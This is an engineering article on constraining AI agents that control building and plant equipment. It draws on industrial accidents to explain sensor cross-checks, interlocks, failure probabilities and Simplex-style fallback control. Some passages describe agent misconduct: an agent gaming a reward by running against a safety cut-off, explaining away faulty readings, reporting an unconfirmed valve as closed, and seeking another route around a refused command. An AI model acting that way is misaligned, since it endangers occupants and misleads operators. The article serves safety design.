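|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs the supply fan while there is smoke in the building | Given | Bad air | The fan must stay off from a smoke alarm until someone resets the fire panel | Trigger a detector and send "fan on". The fan stays off. |
| Agent does not open the damper while people are at work | Not given | Bad air | The damper must be at least 20% open from 07:00 to 19:00, and whenever someone is inside | Send "damper 0%" at noon. It stops at 20%. |
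| Agent stops the fans an hour after painters leave, while fumes remain | Stopped too soon | Bad air | Once someone starts a 12-hour purge, the fans must finish it unless a smoke alarm sounds | Start a purge and send "fans off" after an hour. They keep running. |
| Agent closes the damper while the extract fan and boiler are running | Given | Bad air | The boiler must not burn with the extract fan on unless the damper is at least 40% open | With both running, send "damper 0%". The flame goes out before the damper passes 40%. |
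| Agent does not start the boiler while the pipes are close to freezing | Not given | Freezing water | The boiler must run when a pipe is below 5 °C | Cool a pipe sensor to 4 °C and send "boiler off". The boiler runs. |
| Agent sets the water to 95 °C in a system built for 80 °C | Given (too much) | Overheated water | The setpoint must never exceed 80 °C | Write 95 °C. The controller refuses it. |
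| Agent keeps the boiler burning after the water stops circulating | Held too long | Overheated water | The boiler must shut off within 10 seconds of losing flow | Stop the pump and keep sending "boiler on". The flame goes out in time. |
| Agent locks an exit while someone is inside | Given | People can't get out | Every exit must open from inside with one push, without a badge or power | Send "lock", cut the power and push. The door opens. |
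| Agent unlocks the stairs two minutes after a fire alarm | Too late | People can't get out | Doors on escape routes must unlock within 2 seconds of an alarm | Trigger the alarm while sending "lock". The doors unlock in time. |
| Agent unlocks the street door at 06:00, before reception opens | Too early | Strangers can get in | The street door must stay locked from outside until 08:00 unless there is a fire alarm | Send "unlock" at 06:00. The door stays locked from outside. |

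In these tests, a technician deliberately sends the bad command from the agent's account while the building is empty and checks whether the equipment rejects it, so the results don't depend on the agent's judgement. An instruction such as "ventilate the office responsibly" could not go in the table, because no technician could tell whether the equipment had passed the test. Enforcing the constraints is a separate job and should not rely on the agent.

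The constraints also need to be checked for conflicts. On a freezing night with the damper stuck shut and the extract fan running, the table requires the boiler both to run and to stay off. Stopping the extract fan may satisfy both rules, but if it won't stop, the boiler has to stay off, because poisoning people is much worse than letting pipes burst. Fire safety and security can conflict in a similar way, because a fire alarm unlocks doors that keep strangers out. The building's owner should set these priorities in writing before the agent faces such a conflict.

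### When every device does its job

The table's fourth entry involves three devices that all work correctly. On a cold morning, the agent closes the damper to avoid heating outdoor air. The extract fan keeps removing stale air at its normal speed. With little air coming in to replace it, the pressure in the building falls slightly, and outdoor air enters through any available opening, including the boiler's flue. Air flowing down the flue carries combustion gases into the office, and these can contain carbon monoxide, which is poisonous and has no smell.

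The damper is in the position the agent requested, the fan is at its set speed and the water is at its setpoint, so no device reports a fault. Each manufacturer could show that its product met its specification. The danger comes from the air that the three devices share, and a damper's specification would not normally cover its effect on a flue.

The Azure shutdown had the same pattern, since the air handlers and many of the servers worked as designed. DCD reports that during an outage at an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, the air handlers failed, servers switched off as the temperature rose, and safety systems kept staff out of the building. Keeping people out of a dangerous room is sensible, but it also keeps out anyone who could repair the cooling.

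An agent that acts across several systems makes such combinations more likely, for three reasons. First, it can try far more of them. In an ordinary office, different firms set up the boiler, fans and locks and then mostly leave them alone, so the building spends years in a few familiar states. Ten devices that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and an agent that adjusts all ten every few minutes can soon reach one nobody has seen.

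Second, an agent looking for savings has a reason to try unusual settings, because people have already found the obvious savings and those that remain are often there. The agent at Yokkaichi saved steam by moving its valves in ways the operators had not thought of. In another plant, an equally original move might expose a dangerous interaction that nobody had seen before.

The third reason is that one error can cause several wrong commands. Suppose faulty occupancy data show an empty office while someone is working late. The agent stops the ventilation, turns off the heating and locks the stairs. Three separate controllers with their own sensors would probably not all make the same mistake at once.

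An agent with access to all three systems has an advantage over separate controllers, which can't see each other's equipment. It could check the boiler before closing the damper, and a capable model may well know about flues without being told. But it would have to recognize the danger every time. The constraint on the boiler costs little, so an owner can use it as well as the agent.

Nobody can review 1,024 states one by one, and 20 such devices would have over a million. Working backwards from the office's four hazards is more manageable. For each hazard, the analyst can ask which commands could together cause it, looking for devices that share air, water, power or an escape route. This method puts the damper, fan and boiler in one entry. The analyst needs to repeat the analysis whenever the agent gains access to another device, even one that seems harmless by itself.

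## Checking measurements before acting on them

Most constraints in the office example depend on a measurement. The constraint "The boiler must run when a pipe is below 5 °C" protects the pipes only while the temperature sensor is touching one. If the sensor has fallen off and hangs in a warm cupboard, it reads 20 °C, the boiler stays off and the pipes freeze, even though every device is working as designed.

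The same thing happened in the much larger accidents below. Controllers or valves responded correctly to the measurements they received, but a measurement was false, missing or taken in the wrong place.

### Sensors that moved

At Taum Sauk in Missouri, the utility AmerenUE pumped water to a mountaintop reservoir and later released it through turbines to generate electricity. Three sensors in plastic pipes measured the reservoir's level from the water pressure, which rises with depth. The control program averaged the three readings and stopped the pumps at a preset level. *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by the US energy regulator FERC, describes how the fasteners holding the pipes failed, so the pipes bowed sideways and lifted the sensors. With less water above them, the sensors gave lower readings, and the pumps ran longer.

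AmerenUE had nearly three months' warning. On 25 September 2005, wind-driven waves went over the reservoir wall. Two days later, staff found that the readings were about 0.4 feet (12 cm) too low. They added that amount in the program and removed one sensor from the average. On 3 October they discovered that the pipes had bowed by about 3 feet. They lowered the level at which the last pump would stop by 2 feet, began checking the level by eye once a week, and left the repair until spring. A fixed correction works for a constant error, but these pipes were still moving, and by 14 December the reading was about 4 feet (1.2 m) too low.

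Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps when water touched them. Several changes had weakened this protection:

- Staff had raised the probes to avoid false trips. In November 2004 they were 30 cm and 24 cm below the lowest point of the wall. By December 2005 they were 12 cm and 20 cm above it, so water would spill over the wall before reaching either probe.
- The original program stopped the pumps if either probe got wet. The revised one required both.
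- The probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds.
- Because of a typing error, the program for one of the two pumps never read the probes at all.

FERC estimates that the water peaked about 22 cm above the wall's lowest point. It reached the lower probe, which worked in later tests, but the emergency stop did not trigger because the program needed a signal from both probes. The embankment gave way at about 5:15 a.m. and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, but nobody died. Courthouse News reports that it injured the family of five, while ENR reports three injured children among the five.

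The changes to the probes had an understandable purpose, which was to stop waves from repeatedly setting them off. But FERC doubts that a wave would keep a probe wet for more than a few seconds, and suggests that a 10-second delay would have worked better. Another common way to prevent false trips is to fit three probes and stop the pumps when any two detect water. The pumps then keep running if a wave splashes one probe, but can still stop if one probe is dead.

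The main sensors' readings could also have been combined better, by using the median (the middle value) instead of the average. If three sensors read 40, 41 and 95 cm, the average is 59 cm, which is far from all three readings. The median is 41 cm, so the one wild reading has almost no effect. But voting among sensors this way helps only if they fail separately, and it would not have prevented the failure at Taum Sauk. The sensors shared one support, so they could all be wrong together when it moved. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections meant to be independent.

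### A good reading from the wrong pipe

A gas regulator is a valve that opens further when it senses low pressure and closes when it senses high pressure. In the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, each of Columbia Gas's 14 regulator stations had two regulators in series, one of them a backup. The stations cut the pressure from about 75 psi to the 0.5 psi that home appliances need. Each regulator measured the pressure through a "sensing line", a small connection to the gas main.

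At one station, both sensing lines still ran to a cast-iron main that the company was retiring. Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September 2018, a crew half a mile away isolated that main, following its instructions exactly. The pressure inside the old pipe fell. Both regulators responded by opening fully, and high-pressure gas flowed into the pipes that served people's homes. NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), from the US transport accident investigator, gives the times:

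| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | A control centre in Ohio records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 | The first high-pressure alarm sounds |
| 4:06 | The controller on duty calls a technician |
| 4:11 | The fire department in Lawrence receives word of the emergency |
| 4:30 | A technician at the station hears gas rushing through the regulators, reduces the flow and isolates them |

The control centre could monitor the pressure but could not close a valve. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

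Tests after the accident found nothing wrong with the regulators. The sensing lines were also accurate, since the pressure in the old main really had fallen, so calibrating them would have revealed no fault. The backup regulator did not help because it measured pressure in the same disconnected pipe.

The NTSB had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso in 1977, and in 2015 Columbia's parent company had warned its staff that a regulator would open if its sensing line broke or became isolated. But the warning was about digging, so its precautions applied only within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away. The company had guarded against one cause of the hazard and missed another. STPA is meant to prevent this mistake by starting from the hazard.

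Buildings have a milder version of this problem. If a contractor moves a wall, the sensor labelled "meeting room" can end up in the corridor. An agent can't detect this from the label. The best check is for someone to warm the room by two degrees after any alteration and see which reading rises.

### When no signal looks like a low reading

On 9 September 2010, workers for the utility PG&E were repairing a backup power supply at a gas terminal in Milpitas, California. According to CPUC, the state's utility regulator, a short circuit at 5:21 p.m. cut the power to pressure sensors, which caused valves to open fully. The control system evidently treated a missing signal as zero pressure. In an earlier CPUC account, the valve instead lost its own control signal and opened "as it was designed to do".

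NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) notes that the workers on site did not know the valves had opened until the control centre told them at 5:25 p.m. At 6:11 p.m. a pipeline ruptured about 39 miles away in San Bruno. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured many others and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

The lost signal was only part of the cause. NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) attributes the rupture to a badly welded section of pipe from 1956, which PG&E had failed to find, and treats the rise in pressure as the trigger. CPUC puts the highest pressure recorded near the rupture at 386 psi, only about 3 psi above a peak that the same section had withstood in 2003. A sound pipe would presumably have withstood 386 psi.

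Many industrial sensors distinguish "zero" from "no signal" by sending a current of 4 milliamps for the bottom of their range and 20 for the top. A current of zero therefore means a broken wire or a failed sensor, and a controller can raise a fault instead of calculating a measurement from it.

A gateway can easily hide a sensor fault by turning a missing value into 0 or repeating the last good one. The repeated value is more dangerous because it looks normal. If a sensor fails at noon, the gateway may still report a plausible 21 °C at three in the morning. Every reading an agent receives should therefore include the time of measurement and a mark showing whether it is valid. If the reading is too old or invalid, the software should give the agent the word "fault" and no number. The valve's fail state, which determines what it does in the meantime, is a separate decision.

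### A stuck gauge

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that Tank 912 began filling at about 7 p.m. on 10 December, at 550 m³ an hour. From about 3 a.m. the gauge reading stopped changing, although petrol was still coming in. The tank should have been full by 5:20 a.m.

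A separate high-level switch should have shut off the supply. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's regulators for major industrial hazards, says the switch was inoperable, so the control room had no warning from either device. BTW Media puts the start of the overflow at about 5:37 and the first major explosion just after 6:01. Nobody died, but 43 people were injured, according to CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*.

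The depot had less protection than it appeared to. The gauge had three alarms, set at successively higher levels, but all three depended on the same stuck reading. The switch was separate, but BTW Media explains that it could stay disabled after a test unless someone fitted a padlock correctly. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) reports that the gauge had already stuck repeatedly since the tank was serviced that August.

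Between 3:00 and 5:20, at the stated rate, nearly 1,300 m³ of petrol entered a tank whose gauge showed no rise. The depot had software that could have detected the mismatch. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, operators could enter a tank's intended movement and receive an alarm if the level did not match it. It appears that nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912.

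### Checking a level with arithmetic

A check of this kind is called a mass balance. It compares what has gone into a tank, and what has come out, with the change in level:

expected rise = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area of the tank

A tank is 8 m high and has a floor area of 50 m². A pump adds 2 m³ a minute and nothing flows out, so the level should rise by 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 m, or 4 cm, a minute. The gauge reads 6.00 m at both 2:00 and 2:10, but the level should have risen by 40 cm in that time. If the gauge is stuck and was right at 2:00, the tank will overflow at 2:50.

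Real instruments are never exact, so the check needs a tolerance. Suppose the flow meter can be wrong by 5% and each gauge reading by 2 cm. Over ten minutes the meter's error could explain a gap of 2 cm, and the two gauge readings another 4 cm. A gap of 40 cm is far beyond that. In general, after *t* minutes the tolerance is 4 + 0.2*t* cm:

| Gauge fault | Gap after *t* minutes | Time until the check detects it |
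|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 4*t* cm | Just over 1 minute |
| Shows 90% of the true rise | 0.4*t* cm | 20 minutes |
| Shows 96% of the true rise | 0.16*t* cm | Never |

A mass balance is therefore poor at catching small errors. The comparison also has to run from a fixed starting time, because a program that checked each minute separately would find a gap of only 0.4 cm in the second case, well within the tolerance, and would pass the faulty gauge every time.

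The check can't identify the cause of the mismatch. The flow meter may be reading too high, the tank may be leaking, or someone may have opened an outlet. Any of these is a good reason to stop the pump and send someone to look, and stopping it usually does little harm, so a controller can take that safer action before the cause is known.

At Taum Sauk, comparing the measured rise in water level with the rise expected from pumping would have exposed the problem three days before the breach. On 11 December, both pumps ran for 20 minutes while the reading rose by 0.17 feet. FERC calculates that the level should have risen by nearly 3 feet. On the night of 13 December, less than six hours before the breach, the reading fell by 1.5 feet in a single minute. It then took about 20 minutes of pumping for the reading to recover and rise by another foot or so. The control system recorded the rate of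 change and displayed it to operators, but had no alarm for implausible rates.

Many rate-of-change alarms look only for readings that change too fast. They would catch the sudden fall but miss a stuck gauge, whose reading doesn't change. While a pump is running, the alarm needs a minimum expected rate as well as a maximum. The NTSB describes gas pipeline software that continuously calculates expected pressures and flows and raises an alarm when the measurements disagree, but PG&E did not have this software in 2010.

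### A light that showed the command

Controllers also need to know whether their commands have worked. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It then failed to close (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *IE Bulletin 79-05A*, 1979), and cooling water continued to escape.

A control room light showed that the system had sent an electrical command to close the valve, according to BTW Media, but it did not show the valve's position. Operators stopped the leak about two hours and 22 minutes later by closing another valve downstream. IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The light was one of several problems, and the NRC listed six human, design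 and mechanical failures behind the damage to the reactor core.

The usual way to confirm that a valve has moved is to fit it with a switch that closes an electrical contact when the valve reaches the end of its travel. This is much better evidence than a record of the command, but the switch can stick. It may also be attached to the actuator or the stem, which can move while the part that blocks the flow stays jammed.

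The physical effect of a command is stronger evidence that it worked. If a fuel valve has closed, the flow beyond it should stop within seconds. At Three Mile Island, the operators had such evidence in an unusually hot drain pipe and falling coolant pressure, but it conflicted with a light that suggested the valve was closed. Some effects are slow. A room may take an hour to cool after its radiator valve closes, so a heating system needs to check the valve's position switch first and the room temperature later.

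### Which check would have caught which fault

We can estimate in hindsight how four common checks would have performed in the four accidents that began with a false, lost or misplaced measurement.

| Check | Taum Sauk | San Bruno | Merrimack Valley | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three similar sensors | No, because they shared a support | No, if they shared a power supply | No, if all three measured the old main | Probably, if only one gauge stuck |
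| Different kind of sensor, mounted elsewhere | Yes, at the probes' original height | Yes, with its own power | Yes, on the new main | Yes, if staff had left it working |
| Comparison with pumping or flow | Yes, days earlier | Only after the valves opened | Only after the regulators opened | Yes, more than two hours earlier |
| Treating a lost signal as a fault | No | Yes, if the sensors lost power | No | No |

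A different kind of sensor works best, provided it can also shut off the flow. Two of the sites already had one, but it failed at both because staff had moved it or left it disabled. Later changes can unintentionally remove the independence a sensor had when it was installed. The design of hard limits should also take into account how likely a protective device is to fail when needed. After Merrimack Valley, the NTSB recommended overpressure protection that no single mistake or equipment failure could defeat, and Columbia's parent company began fitting automatic pressure controls and remote monitors to its low-pressure networks.

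These checks are mostly subtraction, so a PLC can do them without an agent. A site that lacks them should probably add them before it adds an agent.

### What an agent can notice

An agent's advantage over a fixed alarm is that it can notice contradictions nobody wrote a rule for. In October 2016, before the Merrimack Valley accident, a construction manager wrote in an email that the sensing lines would eventually move to the new pipe. NTSB found no evidence that anyone wrote a work order for the move, and the email's recipient had left the company by the time of the accident. No pressure alarm could have detected the missing work order. A language model with access to the email, the work plan and the 2015 warning might have noticed that the plan to retire the old main omitted the sensing lines. But it might also have missed a single sentence among thousands of old messages.

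Research on whether language models can reason about sensors gives mixed results. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) asked models to detect and classify faults directly from sensor data. The models did best when given summary statistics instead of raw readings, and several models with specialised prompts were more sensitive to faults than a single model. The models justified their answers in readable detail, but they often struggled to adjust their predictions when faults recurred. This is worrying because the gauge at Buncefield had stuck repeatedly.

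*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that language models don't inherently understand how different sensors interact, and that a wrong answer could mislead operators. It also cites an experiment in which a language model did much better at tuning a water tank's controller than at controlling the tank directly, which is another reason to leave regulation to an ordinary controller.

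Diagnosing a fault on request is easier than noticing one while doing another job. An agent told to fill a tank by 6 a.m. has no particular reason to doubt the level gauge. Published tests that feed a false reading to a language-model agent controlling equipment are hard to find. Until there are more, an owner has to assume that an agent may act on a bad measurement, even if the same model can explain mass balances well when asked.

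Several research designs place a check between the agent and the equipment. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), an external validator checks every action the model proposes, using either formal rules or a simulation of the plant. *From Detection to Action* (2026) studies checking recovery plans before they run, and *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) combines validation with reprompting, which gives the model another attempt.

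Simulating an action before carrying it out is a sensible way to catch a bad plan, but it offers less protection against a bad reading. Suppose a tank is nearly full, its gauge is stuck at 6 m, and the agent proposes pumping for ten more minutes. A validator that also starts its simulation from 6 m will predict a final level of 6.40 m and approve the action. The validator needs its own measurements, or at least a mass balance check on the ones it shares with the agent.

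### Explaining a reading away

A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, including a faulty sensor reading. If a gauge stays flat while a pump is running, the model might conclude that "the outlet is probably matching the inflow" and continue. People also explain away bad readings. Staff at Taum Sauk knew for more than two months that the sensors were unreliable, according to Missouri regulators quoted by Water Power Magazine. They relied on a correction that seemed reasonable at the time. An agent could make such corrections much faster, and its fluent explanation might persuade an operator who would have questioned the number alone.

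One safeguard is to let the agent respond to a doubtful reading only by acting more cautiously. If it suspects a sensor, it may stop the pump, switch to a slower rate or call someone. It may not ignore an alarm, add an offset to a reading or drop a sensor from a vote. Only a person who has looked at the equipment may authorize those changes, and each needs an expiry date so that a temporary correction doesn't stay in place indefinitely. This rule will cause some unnecessary stops. Where stopping is dangerous, the designers will have to choose another safe action in advance.

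An agent can also repeat the mistake of the Three Mile Island light. It calls a software function to close a valve, the function returns "success", and the agent tells the operator that the valve is closed. But "success" may mean only that the network accepted the message. The status display should therefore have separate entries for "command sent" and "position confirmed", and ordinary software should fill in "position confirmed" from the valve's own switch or a flow reading. If no confirmation arrives within the valve's normal travel time, the display should show a fault, even if the agent has reported that the valve is closed.

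## Setting limits the agent cannot change

Cross-checks will miss some bad readings, and an agent can send a harmful command even when the readings are correct. Equipment that can injure people therefore needs limits the agent cannot override. Separate protective devices can enforce these limits, but they sometimes fail, and people sometimes switch them off for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

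### Why protection is separate from control

In the earlier example, a PLC holds a reactor at 150 °C and a safety instrumented system cuts the heat at 180 °C. Engineers keep the two systems separate so that a single fault doesn't both overheat the reactor and disable the cut-off. Programming the cut-off into the PLC and using one temperature sensor for both could save money, but if that sensor stuck at 150 °C while the reactor got hotter, the cut-off would never trigger.

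Testing a limit is also more useful when a separate device enforces it. Engineers retune control programs and add features, and the supplier of an AI agent may replace its model several times a year. Each change can invalidate earlier test results. A rule such as "cut the heat above 180 °C" has one input and one output, so a technician can test it thoroughly, and the result stays valid as long as nobody changes the device.

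The extra hardware costs money and causes some unnecessary shutdowns when its sensor fails. It would be excessive for limiting room temperature in an office, but the office's boiler should have a separate high-temperature cut-off.

### The chance that a protective device fails

A shut-off valve may stay open for years, and if it seizes in that time, nobody notices until a proof test reveals the failure or someone needs the valve to close. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

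Let λ be the rate of such failures per hour and T the number of hours between proof tests. The chance that the valve has failed is close to zero just after a test and rises steadily to about λT just before the next one. Its average is half the maximum:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ (one failure in 57 years) and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.0088, so the valve would fail to close about once in every 114 times it was needed. Testing every six months would halve the figure, and testing every five years would raise it to 0.044. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs are quick. A complete protective system also needs a sensor and logic, and their failure probabilities add to the valve's.

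A second valve in the same pipe helps, because either can stop the flow. If the two failed independently, the average chance of finding both dead would be (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.0001. (The divisor is 3 and not 4 because both valves are likeliest to have failed at the same time, just before a test.) But the valves may share a dirty air supply, a bad batch of seals or a technician who reassembles both wrongly. Suppose 10% of failures affect both valves. Then:

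average for the pair ≈ (0.9λT)² ÷ 3 + 0.1 × λT ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096

| Arrangement | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valve | – | – | 0.0088 |
| Two valves, either can stop the flow | 0.00008 | 0.00088 | 0.00096 |
| Three valves, any can stop the flow | 0.000001 | 0.00088 | 0.00088 |

Common causes account for 91% of the pair's total, so adding a third identical valve would help very little. Reducing the common-cause share from 10% to 5% would lower the pair's total to about 0.0005. One way to do this is to use a different type of valve with its own air supply. The 10% is an estimate and can be badly wrong. The true share was much higher at Taum Sauk, where one loose support displaced all the level sensors.

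### How often the agent needs its protection

These probabilities apply each time the protection has to act, so the agent's behaviour matters as much as the hardware. For rare demands, engineers multiply:

accidents per year ≈ demands per year × average probability of failure on demand

An agent that triggers the single valve once every two years would cause 0.5 × 0.0088 = 0.0044 accidents a year, or one every 228 years. An agent that triggers it monthly would cause 12 × 0.0088 = 0.105 accidents a year, or one every 9.5 years.

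The second answer can't be right, because accidents can't happen more often than the valve fails, which is once in 57 years. Suppose the valve seizes in March and an accident follows in April. The accident reveals the fault and the owner repairs the valve, so each failure can cause at most one accident. The simple product counts another accident in May and so on until the yearly test.

A better estimate counts only the valve failures that a demand finds before the next test does. With D demands a year, and with λ and T now measured in years:

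accidents per year ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ DT]

| Agent triggers the protection | Simple product | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Once in two years | One accident in 228 years | One in 268 years |
| Once a year | One in 114 years | One in 155 years |
| Once a month | One in 9.5 years | One in 62 years |

IEC 61508, the international standard for these systems, sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. When demands are more frequent than that, engineers use the device's rate of dangerous failure per hour. A yearly proof test then does little good, because a demand will usually expose a fault before the test does.

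The agent that needs protection every month still causes accidents about four times as often as the one that needs it every two years. It may also wear out the valve and so raise λ, an effect the table does not include. Worse, an agent rewarded for output may learn to run the reactor at 178 °C because the cut-off always prevents overheating, which makes the protection part of normal control. To prevent this, the owner can set the agent's own limit well below the cut-off, at 160 °C for example, and withdraw its write access after any trip until someone has explained the cause.

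### Three interlocks that people defeated

The arithmetic also holds only if the protection is switched on. If staff bypass an interlock for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, they add 0.01 to its probability of failure, which is more than the single valve's hardware contributes. The effect can be much worse, because people tend to bypass interlocks during start-ups and repairs, when trouble is more likely.

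The Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas, in rows of similar reactors. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve shut while the pressure inside was above 10 psi. On 23 April 2004, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), an operator who was cleaning one reactor probably went by mistake to another in the same position in the next group. That reactor was running at about 70 psi, so the valve would not open. He probably thought it was faulty, connected an emergency air hose directly to its actuator and forced it open. Vinyl chloride escaped and exploded, killing five people, including the operator.

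The hose was meant to let staff bypass the interlock if a reactor overheated, so that they could open its bottom valve and let the contents expand into an empty reactor. Operators needed a supervisor's permission to use the hose, but the supervisor did not have to be present, and nothing physically prevented an operator from connecting it. Operators on the lower floor also had no radio or intercom, so they had to climb the stairs to check a reactor's status.

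A hazard review in 1992 had recommended replacing the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key, but nobody implemented this. About two months before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission on a running reactor. The company retrained its staff and set a 1 April deadline for a new design, but the people responsible could not agree on one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says physical control of the hoses, combined with a site-wide bypass policy, would probably have prevented the deaths. A pressure gauge beside the valve might also have helped, because it would have shown the operator why the valve was shut.

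An AI agent could make the same mistake. If it sends "open" and gets back only "failed", it may assume a fault and look for another way to open the valve. The refusal should state the reason, such as "pressure 70 psi, limit 10 psi", and the agent should have no other way to open the valve.

**Sterigenics, Ontario, California, 19 August 2004.** This plant sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, an explosive gas. After each cycle, a pump removed most of the gas from the chamber, and repeated washes removed the rest. Opening the door then vented the chamber to a pollution-control device with an open flame. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), technicians checked a chamber after a gas-injection alert, found no fault, and ran a calibration cycle with 125 pounds (57 kg) of gas and no products inside. They wanted to return the chamber to service and asked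 their supervisor to let them skip the washes.

They reasoned, plausibly, that the washes removed gas absorbed by the products, so an empty chamber would not need them. The supervisor agreed and gave a technician the override password. But the first evacuation removed only 55–60% of the gas. About 50 pounds remained, at a concentration of roughly 18%, and 2.6% is enough to explode. The gas reached the flame, which travelled back through the duct and blew up the chamber. Flying glass injured four people in the control room, but by luck nobody was near the chamber.

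A gas monitor that kept the door locked while explosive gas remained would have stopped them, whatever they believed. National safety bodies had recommended monitoring, and Sterigenics had suitable instruments on some of its other sterilisers. The chamber's existing sensors measured pressure, which could not show how much of the remaining gas was explosive. The plant's first hazard review had considered the door being opened with gas inside, but listed the consequence as "no effect" because it assumed the automatic controls would prevent harm.

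**Bayer CropScience, Institute, West Virginia, 28 August 2008.** A tank at this pesticide plant broke down waste containing methomyl, an insecticide that releases heat as it decomposes. The safe method was to fill the tank partly with solvent, heat it to about 135 °C and add the waste slowly, so that the methomyl decomposed as it arrived. In a cold tank, methomyl would accumulate and could later react all at once. One interlock therefore kept the feed valve shut until the tank was hot, and another kept it shut until liquid was circulating.

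The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) found that both interlocks on a tank were off during a restart with a new control system. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, and programmers had left the flow interlock bypassed. At 4 a.m. an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated tank, and the night shift did not tell the day shift. The temperature began to climb that evening, and at 10:33 p.m. the tank exploded, killing two workers whom the control room had sent to investigate the rising pressure.

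ISHN's *CSB chairman cites process safety problems in August 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion* reports testimony that operators had to bypass safety devices because the tank's heater was too small, and that managers had long known about the heater. A larger heater would have removed the reason for the bypass. The control system could also have prevented the feed from starting while any bypass was active. A password protected the temperature interlock, and board operators were not supposed to have access to it, but they evidently bypassed the interlock anyway.

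A 2005 hazard review assumed that the temperature interlock would work and that operators would follow the procedure, so it judged the tank adequately protected. The original designers had concluded that no pressure-relief system could save the tank if it contained too much methomyl. The whole safety case therefore depended on the interlock, which people routinely switched off. Anyone who plans to rely on an existing interlock to contain an agent should first ask the operators how often they bypass it.

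### Rules for a legitimate bypass

Some bypasses are necessary. A technician has to disable a sensor to replace it, and a pump can't start if its interlock requires flow before the pump has begun to turn. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites industry guidance that calls for a formal policy, a time limit, monitoring of the process during the bypass, and notice to everyone affected. After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's three other PVC plants began requiring a manager's signature, substitute safeguards, and a new review every 24 hours for bypasses.

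A second person should approve the bypass and go to the equipment. Formosa's Delaware City plant had put two locks on each reactor valve and given the keys to two people. In May 2005 the control room operator, who could not leave the post, gave one key to the cleaning operator, who went to the wrong reactor and opened both locks. The second person also has to understand the hazard. At Sterigenics the supervisor made the same mistake as the technicians.

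Every bypass needs a time limit. At Bayer, more than 18 hours passed between the start of the feed and the explosion. If the temperature interlock had come back on after four hours, it should have closed the feed valve because the tank was cold, and someone would have had to ask why.

The bypass should also set off an alarm that the control room can't permanently silence. The hose at Illiopolis set off no such alarm. Operators who saw the pressure falling probably thought a part had failed, and they stayed to fix it for up to five minutes while the gas spread. With an alarm, they might have known that someone had forced the valve open, though staying would still have been dangerous.

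Finally, the protection should return automatically, so that no one has to remember to restore it at the end of a tiring shift. A timer or a key that springs back when released can do this. For the pump, the controller can ignore the flow sensor for the first ten seconds after each start. If restoring an interlock could stop the process at a dangerous moment, a warning 15 minutes beforehand gives the second person time to renew the bypass or shut the process down in an orderly way.

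An agent should have no part in approving the bypass of a protection. While the bypass is active, the agent should only be able to give advice, because its usual permissions are based on the protection working.

### Checks between the agent and the actuator

A safety instrumented system acts only when something has already gone wrong in the process. The simplest checks that can stop a bad command earlier are fixed ranges and rate limits in the PLC. Suppose the PLC accepts office setpoints from 18 to 24 °C and moves them by no more than 1 °C every half hour. If the agent requests 35 °C when the setpoint is 21 °C, the PLC should usually reject the request and stay at 21 °C, because such a request suggests that something is wrong with the agent. It could instead trim the request to 24 °C and take 90 minutes to get there. The PLC can also limit how often a compressor starts.

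The controller needs rules that link devices as well as a range for each one, because a setting within a device's range can still be unsafe depending on what another device is doing. Closing a damper, for example, can be deadly while an old boiler is burning gas.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines an advanced controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A small program monitors the equipment and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Choosing when to switch is difficult. For example, the level in a tank 8 m high might rise 4 cm a minute while the pump runs. The program checks the level once a minute, the inlet valve takes three minutes to close, and the gauge may read 2 cm too low. The level could rise 4 × (1 + 3) = 16 cm after it reaches the switching point, so the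 program must switch at 8.00 − 0.16 − 0.02 = 7.82 m or lower. If someone later fits a pump twice as powerful, the safe switching point falls to 7.66 m, and the tank could overflow at the old setting.

Google's cooling system similarly returned to conventional control after a violation. In a Simplex system, a person should normally decide when to give control back to the agent. Otherwise the two controllers may alternate every few minutes.

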